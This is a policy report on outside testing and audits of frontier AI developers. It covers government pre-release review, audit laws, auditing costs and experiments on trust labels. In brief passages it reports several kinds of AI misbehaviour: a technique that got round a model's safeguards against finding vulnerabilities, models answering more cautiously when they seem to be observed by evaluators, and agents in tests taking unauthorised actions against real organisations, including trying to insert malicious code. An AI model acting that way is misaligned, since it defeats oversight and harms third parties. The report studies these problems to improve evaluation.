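A company could measure what outsiders add by having its own team and an outside team test the same version separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's team finds 20 flaws and the outsiders find 12, with 6 on both lists, so the outsiders have added 6. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. The company's team found half of the outsiders' 12. If its 20 are also about half of all the flaws, there are about 40 in total. The two teams found 26 between them, which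 leaves about 14. The true number is probably higher, since both teams are likely to notice the same easy flaws. Neither company's account includes such a comparison.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount*. In these tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as intended at least as reliably overall as Anthropic's own models, but some models showed worrying behaviour.

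This review came after release, since OpenAI was already selling o3 and o4-mini, but it shows that competitors can examine each other's products without making their secrets public. As in the AES contest, a rival has the skill to find mistakes and a reason to look for them. However, two companies that expect to test each other again also have a reason to be polite, and publishing a finding does not show that anyone corrected the behaviour.

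### The US government's 30-day review

President Trump cancelled an order at the start of his term in 2025 that had asked developers to test their models for safety and report on those with possible military uses. His administration changed course in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos and other models proved extremely good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships, the first of which, with OpenAI and Anthropic, dated from 2024.

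An executive order followed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

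Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select. A developer that releases the model to these partners first could therefore wait more than 30 days before releasing it to the public. News reports have often described the 30 days as the period before public release.

How much that time delays a release depends on what else the developer is doing. Suppose it finishes training a model on 1 March and needs 30 days for its own safety checks. If the government tests the model during those days, the review adds no delay. If the government waits for the finished product, a 30-day review moves the release from 31 March to 30 April. The reported terms are closer to the second case. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes officials asking for models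 as near to launch as possible. Testers then see almost exactly what customers will get, but the developer has little time left for a redesign like Anthropic's.

The developer's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. That would reduce the risk from companies using powerful models internally before anyone else has checked them. It would also make the delay more damaging to the company, which could not make full use of its best model in its own research for up to a month.

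### Complaints from smaller developers

The White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on 4 August but did not publish it. The definitions, thresholds and list of trusted partners remained secret. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

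Accounts differ on how exclusive the briefing was. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the guests included some smaller companies, while one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to have had the least say.

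The framework reportedly covers only closed models. This could help open-weight developers catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles. But some of them fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, and they do not know whether they may submit their own. It is too early to say which effect is larger because no sales figures exist. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

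Even a published framework would put small firms at some disadvantage. A company with one product has nothing else to sell during a 30-day wait, and it has fewer engineers to spare for testers' questions.

### Two releases held up in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

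Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models could have done the same things, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. If Anthropic is right about the danger, customers got a less convenient product and very little extra safety. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

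OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. The company had been showing it to officials for about a month and planned to release it publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to only about 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* gives the general release date as 9 July, which was 13 days later than OpenAI had planned. Anthropic had Fable 5 back on sale for the last eight of those days.

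Neither company has published what these weeks cost it. They were short compared with the months an FDA clearance usually takes, but frontier developers replace their models within months, so each week is a larger part of a model's useful life. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such restrictions keep the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others, and should not become the long-term default.

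Critics concluded that the programme was voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, any developer would treat a government request as an order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, made a similar complaint. The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI said it had agreed because doing so was the quickest way to a wide release. That explanation is compatible with the critics' view, since a company that feared a longer delay if it refused would say the same.

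The Fable 5 withdrawal is weak evidence about the cost of testing before release, because another company's researchers made the finding after the launch and export controls took the model off the market. The GPT-5.6 delay is better evidence, but it happened before the framework existed.

### Why a clean result proves little

Testers can show that a flaw is real by reproducing it, but if they find none, the model may be safe or may have behaved differently because of the test. In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models adapted to that person. When the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically.

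The differences were small on average, but they still matter for safety tests because an average can hide a rare but serious change, and a tester who resembles a company employee may see the model at its most careful. Testers have also lost one way of spotting the problem, because newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they recognise the person, as older ones sometimes did. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

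Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, would sample a model's work when the model does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replied that such sampling cannot reveal new problems before they happen. A company can collect ordinary conversations only once people are using the model, after the pre-release review has ended.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. Standard evaluations cap how much computing an AI agent may use, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changed both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve. A test with a low cap may therefore miss what a determined attacker who can pay for more computing could get from the same model.

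OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from their work in 2025 that testers find more in long collaborations than in single evaluations, because they need time to learn how a system works. The British institute had about three months to test OpenAI's safeguards, while the American framework allows at most 30 days.

It is impossible to calculate how often outside testing leads to a repair, because no one has published how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations found a serious flaw. Some of those evaluations covered models that the public has never seen. The public knows about the cases that companies chose to describe, all of which ended in a fix. A developer that received a damaging report and released the model anyway would have little reason to write about it.

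### Who pays for the testing

Taxpayers cover most of government testers' own costs, so government testing avoids the main weakness of audits paid for by the client. The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing equipment. Dividing its budget by the number of models tested would greatly overstate the cost of a test, because the institute also does research and supports outside teams.

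Outside testing takes developers' staff time and computing power. OpenAI built special configurations for the British testers, and Anthropic kept up daily communication during the busiest periods. In June 2026 Anthropic also promised the US government dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, but did not say how large either would be. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, but it might have done so without any outside review.

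### Tests that reached real systems

Several tests in 2026 affected people who had never agreed to take part. In July the British institute gave models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to measure their hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a person rejected it. Investigators found no real-world harm, and the institute said that the set-up did not reflect commercial use.

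Private testing also went wrong. A Meta model broke into another company's system and changed it because Irregular had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents a week earlier, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* links to its report of a fourth. The Hugging Face breach began during an evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model.

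These accidents are only partly due to outside review, since a developer that wants to know how well its model can hack has to run dangerous tests anyway. But each additional tester needs a secure environment, which adds another chance for a mistake. The British institute is now building new network controls and live monitoring.

The accidents also revealed behaviour that developers needed to know about. Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The company cautioned that the simulation does not predict real behaviour. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the institute's findings.

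Anthropic responded to the incidents by pausing some outside cybersecurity tests and tightening its controls. It then declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, as the Financial Times reported in September. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which might explain the refusal. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, but the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, which was under the same restriction after the US government's review.

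## Laws and pledges requiring audits of frontier AI developers

Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from British testers because no law required it to take part in their testing. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, although the auditor will not have to test any models. The White House has instead obtained voluntary pledges from six companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. All cost figures for these audits are forecasts, because the Illinois audits have not begun and the White House set no deadline for completing the audits the six companies pledged.

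### The Illinois act

The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

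The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory owned by a large company is covered. California and New York use the same revenue threshold in their laws on frontier developers, but neither state requires an audit.

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits these to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and controls models that only its own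 staff use.

Each year, an auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, describes any important departures and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay release if the model scores above 60 per cent. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test and what managers did with the result. But the act does not require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether 60 per cent is a safe limit.

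The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and to all the materials the audit reasonably requires, though the company can insist that auditors read the materials on its premises and take no notes away. The act does not require state accreditation or a periodic change of auditor, and it does not stop a company from replacing a critical auditor, as X did in Europe.

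Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must generally explain why. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Officials may therefore know no more than the public about what the company removed.

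A company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. The same penalties apply if it breaks its own framework, so an unfavourable audit could lead to a fine, unlike under New York City's hiring law. This gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks, because a commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than one that names a test and a score.

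### Rival proposals and voluntary promises

California was nearly the first to require audits. Its governor vetoed a 2024 bill that included them, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried again the next year with SB 53, a narrower bill on frontier models. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes an amendment requiring yearly audits from 2030, which would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the clause on 2 September 2025, according to *AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause during drafting. According to the memo, both clauses were removed to make the bills easier to pass.

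A New York legislator has since proposed bringing audits back. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would fill several gaps in the Illinois approach. The auditor would check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings, and would itself publish the summary. The attorney general could inspect the full report. From 2029, companies could use only state-accredited auditors.

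Two members of Congress from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the director of CAISI would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one. Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of body, emphasises in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that these organisations would use their own tools to examine the models, not just review the company's paperwork. The audit and transparency requirements would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

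The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the federal draft more burdensome than the EU's rules for high-risk systems because the draft requires an outside assessment. The code of practice for general-purpose models that the European Commission published in July 2025 is a closer comparison.

The EU code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show they meet their legal duties. As *AI Audits* explains, the developer writes a report on each model and includes any results from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers. If it has none, it must explain why. A developer can therefore follow the code without an outside evaluation if the regulator accepts its explanation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

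The White House accord is weaker still. Six companies signed it in September 2026, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed in December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor hired on time may spend the first month with no agreed minimum to check against.

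| Rule or pledge | Status | Who may do the audit | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Any qualified auditor the developer chooses | Compliance with the framework rules, and internal controls |
| New York bill | Introduced in July 2026 | The developer's choice, but only accredited auditors from 2029 | Compliance with the framework, redactions and public statements |
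| Federal draft | Discussion draft | A body licensed by CAISI | The models themselves |
| EU code | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Qualified independent evaluators | Models and their security, unless the developer explains why not |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | An external auditor | Model safety |

A developer might have to satisfy several of these regimes at once. *AI Audits* suggests preparing one file for each model, based on the EU code's report, and adding whatever each state requires. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if state officials find that law at least roughly equivalent. A federal law that doesn't require independent audits would not qualify.

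### Four levels of assurance

Two developers could both say they had passed an audit even if one auditor spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, which they call very uncertain.

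| Level | Time needed | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of the model, and the company's own statements | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of logs and decisions, and repeats of the company's tests | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
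| 3: high | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor might test a model for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would largely have to trust the company about which model it was selling and how it had trained that model.

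At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, read the records of its release decisions and confirm that the tested model was the one on sale. These checks could reveal that a company had published only its best results. They would probably miss a secret training project, because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

At level 3, the auditor would follow major decisions as the company made them and could examine any part of its work. Someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Level 4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect the company's buildings at short notice and check its computing hardware for tampering.

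Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought enough investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 possible in late 2027.

The Illinois audit resembles level 2 in its examination of internal controls, but the act does not require the model tests that even a level 1 auditor would run, so the audit does not fit neatly into any level. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for frontier AI. Until they do, the depth of the audit will depend largely on what the company agrees to buy.

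### A body to inspect the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to create a non-profit body that would do for AI what the PCAOB does for financial audits. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine careless auditors or withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the standards. A non-profit could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

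The body could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the conclusions. The pollution trial in Gujarat used a similar check, and false reports fell sharply. But repeating even a fifth of the work would add to the cost of a frontier audit.

The proposal calls for several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, to guard against capture. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove members. Some of the proposal's contributors have an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. An inspector could make those organisations' work more credible, but could also expose poor work.

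This plan may work poorly with so few clients. The PCAOB compares firms that each audit many companies. If ten developers qualified as large and five auditors shared them equally, each auditor would have two clients. An auditor that lost one would lose half of its frontier work, and the inspector would have too few audits to tell whether an auditor had been careless or unlucky.

The federal draft would make CAISI the inspector, and the New York bill would give that role to a state office. The Illinois act creates no inspector. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until a law creates such a body, AI companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality.

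### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have voluntarily gone further than Illinois will require. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

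OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each organization has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An embedded evaluator can notice things that a yearly auditor would miss. If staff skip a safety test in March to meet a deadline and write the paperwork in June, an auditor who arrives in December may see only a complete file, while an evaluator who was there in March could have seen that the test was skipped. Embedded evaluators also have more time to learn how a company's systems work.

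The redaction rights are reasonable if the companies use them only for trade secrets and security details, but readers of a redacted report cannot check this. A delay could matter more than a redaction. If a company releases a model on 1 March and an evaluator's warning appears on 1 May, customers will have used the model for two months without the warning. Evaluators could partly remedy these problems by stating how many passages the company removed and how long it delayed the report.

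Critics fear that companies will capture their evaluators. Evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions, and a harsh report could end access that their organisation values. They may also hope to work for the company one day. People in this field do move between policy and industry. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, has one contributor who now works at Anthropic and another who now works at OpenAI. Both were writing about policy rather than auditing a company, but auditors come from much the same small pool of experts.

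Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving between audit work and industry, in either direction. The New York bill would let the state impose one on auditors' employees who want to join a developer. A bank cannot ask its regulators' examiners to leave, so in that respect they have a stronger position than METR's staff. But METR's staff depend less on the company under review than Boeing's delegated reviewers did, and they can publish what they find.

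### What an audit might cost

No one has measured the cost of a required frontier audit. For a related law, New York's RAISE Act, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly half to one and a half full-time jobs. Language models produced the figures, so they are not based on any company's records. The RAISE Act is also mainly a transparency law with no audit requirement, so the work of complying with it is a poor guide to the work an audit would require.

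The estimate is still useful for a rough calculation of how the burden varies with size. Suppose two developers need an audit. One has just crossed the Illinois threshold, with $500 million of revenue a year. The other earns $17 billion a quarter, which is what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- **Revenue:** The large firm keeps earning at the same rate, which makes $68 billion a year.
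- **Audit fee:** Both pay $1 million, the lowest figure that Brundage and colleagues suggest for a level 2 audit.
- **Staff time:** Both spend 2,810 hours, the top of the AEI range, at an invented cost of $200 an hour.
- **Delay:** Both release a new model 30 days late. The model would have raised sales by 10 per cent, an invented figure, and neither firm ever recovers the lost sales.

| | Firm at the threshold | Large firm |
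|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $68 billion |
| Audit fee | $1 million | $1 million |
| Staff time | $562,000 | $562,000 |
| Fee and staff time as a share of revenue | 0.31% | 0.002% |
| Cost of a 30-day delay | $4.1 million | $559 million |
| Delay as a share of revenue | 0.8% | 0.8% |

As a share of revenue, the fee and staff time are 136 times as large for the smaller firm. The real gap would probably be narrower, because a larger company has more to audit. But if the large firm paid $5 million and used ten times as many staff hours, its direct cost would still be about 0.016 per cent of revenue, a twentieth of the smaller firm's share.

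The delay costs both firms more than the audit does. The smaller firm would lose more from the delay even if the new model raised sales by only 4 per cent. The example assumes the same loss of sales for both firms, so the delay costs them the same share of revenue, but in practice the loss would depend on each firm's competitors.

An Illinois audit should not delay a release, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and does not approve releases. The 30 days in the example match the longest review under the US government's voluntary testing framework. A developer trying to keep costs down would therefore have more reason to worry about compulsory approval before release than about a yearly audit.

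The calculation leaves out the costs that could follow from disclosure. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report may give regulators a "roadmap" to a company's weaknesses. The calculation also omits the practice audit that Levi and colleagues suggest a developer might commission before 2028, and each developer's share of what Illinois spends to run the scheme.

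A level 2 audit, at $1 million or more, could cost as much as Illinois's largest fine for a first violation. A company that cared only about money might skip the audit and pay the fine once, although the limit rises to $3 million for later violations and the publicity could drive away customers. Employers in New York City had similar reasons to ignore the city's hiring law, but a missing audit would be much easier to notice in Illinois, which has only a few companies to watch.

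### Why OpenAI supports required audits

OpenAI supports required audits of frontier developers and has commercial reasons to do so. A national rule could spare it from dealing with a different one in each state, and would also bind its competitors. Without a rule, a company that commissions audits spends money and time that its rivals can put into their next models. OpenAI already has four outside organisations assessing its work, so it might have to change less than a competitor with none. But it would lose the advantage of standing out as a volunteer.

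OpenAI also wants a mild audit requirement. Fathom compares its blueprint with Anthropic's proposal and the federal draft, and finds that OpenAI's provides the least power to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government an advisory role, while the federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block or deter a release if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk. Saving money is less likely to explain Anthropic's support for a stricter rule, because the delay in the worked example costs a company of its size more than $500 million.

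Critics see large companies' support for audit rules as a sign that the rules protect those companies from competition. A fixed cost is easier to bear for a company with more revenue, as companies found under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Large developers can also send more experts to the meetings on what auditors will check, so the standards may end up modelled on those developers' own procedures. A smaller competitor would then have to copy those procedures even if it had found a cheaper way to be safe.

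The size threshold removes much of this objection. A start-up with $20 million of revenue would spend about 8 per cent of it on the fee and staff time in the example, but the Illinois act exempts it from the audit. California's committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 for this reason, and the final law set it at $500 million. At that size, direct costs of 0.31 per cent of revenue are unlikely to determine which companies survive. The RAISE Act covers only models that took more than $100 million of computing to train, and the fee and staff time in the example are less than 2 per cent of that.

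Small firms below a threshold can still face pressure from customers to get audited. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses, and expect insurers and investors to ask for them too. If large developers all have audit reports, a hospital may hesitate to buy from a start-up that has none. The start-up would then have to pay for an audit that the law does not require, or lose the sale.

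Exempting small firms also creates a safety risk, because a developer with modest revenue may build a dangerous model. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to warn legislators if less wealthy developers might pose a catastrophic risk, so that legislators could decide whether to extend the law to them. A lower revenue threshold would cover more of these developers but would strengthen the argument about entrenchment.

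### Too few auditors

Few people know both how to audit a company and how to test a frontier model. *AI Audits* suggests that a large accounting firm lead each audit and hire a specialist evaluator for the technical work. The Illinois act allows this, since auditors may bring in outside experts. But the accounting firm could then have to sign conclusions it cannot check, and Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become unclear who is responsible when several organisations share an audit.

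California's clause would have given the industry more than four years to train new auditors, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available under the Illinois act at roughly a year and a half. The White House accord gave six companies about three months from signing to hire auditors. Some leading evaluators are already busy, and METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

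A shortage of auditors could raise prices and lower the quality of audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the industry can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners. They suggest training academic researchers to do audits, since they often have the technical skills and could use the extra income. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Without it, a small evaluator might refuse to examine the riskiest models, because one lawsuit from a developer could cost it far more than its fee.

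More auditors would not solve every problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to design, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Either problem could lead two well-staffed audit teams to different conclusions about the same company.

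Some supporters of audits expect automation to relieve the shortage and cut the cost of complying. Software could collect records, repeat a company's tests after every update and alert the auditor when a model on sale differs from the one the auditor examined. An AI system could also search documents too sensitive to leave the company and give the auditor a summary. Brundage and colleagues think that such tools, and spreading the set-up cost over several years, could make audits cheaper over time.

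They add that the savings may disappear, because more dangerous models may justify more spending on computing for tests. If automation halved the cost of a test but auditors then ran it twice as often, the developer would pay the same for a more thorough audit. Automated auditors would also need checking. An auditor who relied on a developer's model to summarise the developer's records would have to check whether the model had left anything out.

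## Experiments on whether outside review raises trust in AI

The studies of New York City's bias audits and the EU's platform audits did not measure public trust, so the evidence on trust comes from experiments and polls. In most of the experiments, people reported more trust in AI after reading that outsiders had approved it. But nearly all the products were imaginary, and no participant had to rely on one.

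### Certification labels

Few people will read an audit report, so researchers have mostly tested certification labels, marks showing that a product has passed a review. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people whose mix of ages and genders matched the Swiss population. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same uses again as if the AI had earned it.

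Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. No comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label, so some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers were testing. The low-stakes ratings also had less room to rise.

To avoid the first problem, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, showed an invented label to only some participants. In the first of their three experiments, 128 people imagined applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. On seven-point scales, those who saw the label rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher and their intention to use such systems 1.10 points higher. The researchers recruited this convenience sample through social media and direct messages. Most participants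 were young, and about two-thirds lived in Germany.

The second experiment had 232 participants, recruited in the same way, and added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The detailed label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.63 points, and the simple one raised it by 2.06. But the simple label's effect was less than half as large in the first experiment, which used the same scenario, so neither figure is a reliable guide to a label's effect elsewhere.

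The third experiment is the strongest. Its 846 participants roughly matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised trust in the system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06 and the intention to use it from 3.40 to 4.04. Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, the label moved the average participant from mildly reluctant to use the system to neutral. Unlike in the Swiss survey, the effect was about as large for music recommendations as for hiring.

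These labels were unusually clear. Participants read that a label means a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", which comes close to telling them how to answer. Real audit results are rarely so clear. A New York bias audit, for example, produces a table of ratios, with no verdict on whether the software is trustworthy.

### Products without a label

In the third experiment, participants also rated a second AI system, which never had a label. Only some of them had seen a label on the first system. The table shows their average intention to use each system, on a scale from 1 to 7.

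| | First system | Second system, never labelled |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw a label on the first system | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| People who saw no label | 3.40 | 3.32 |

The label raised the first system's score by 0.64 points and lowered the second system's by 0.29, so almost a third of the advantage it gave the first system came from the second system's loss. Trust in the second system's competence also fell, by about 0.3 points.

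This loss may be smaller in a real market, because the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a label, and few companies would advertise that. But the two systems also did different jobs. For example, one screened job applicants and the other university applicants, or one recommended music and the other television series. A label might do more damage to a direct competitor, especially if the labelled company's salespeople mention the label.

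This result supports the concern that companies exempt from a law like the Illinois act could lose customers to audited competitors. Requiring every company to be audited would remove this disadvantage, but companies could then no longer use audits to stand out, a benefit British companies gained from voluntary audits.

Scharowski and colleagues point out that if labels are voluntary, people cannot tell whether an unlabeled product failed its audit or was never audited. Researchers had similar difficulty telling why some New York employers posted no audit.

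### Who people want as the reviewer

A survey experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a conference in 2026, tested audits instead of labels. Respondents viewed companies more favourably for having their AI audited, but valued internal audits less than external ones.

The Swiss respondents held similar views. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49 per cent named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and only 5 per cent a company. This is a problem for audits paid for by the company under review. People might accept a private audit firm as independent, but participants in interviews before the survey wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they assess.

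Polls show broad support for outside testing:

- **Nine countries:** The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* found widespread support for AI safety testing in 2023.
- **United States:** According to Gallup, majorities of Americans favour testing by independent experts. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred this both to companies' assessments of themselves and to direct testing by the government.
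- **Powerful AI:** In a survey of 2,000 American adults, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a poll that asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, while 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In the same poll, 43 per cent thought the AI industry's proposals for regulating itself were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

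People's preference for government oversight is weaker when they have to weigh it against other features of a policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. The policies differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices when several vary at once.

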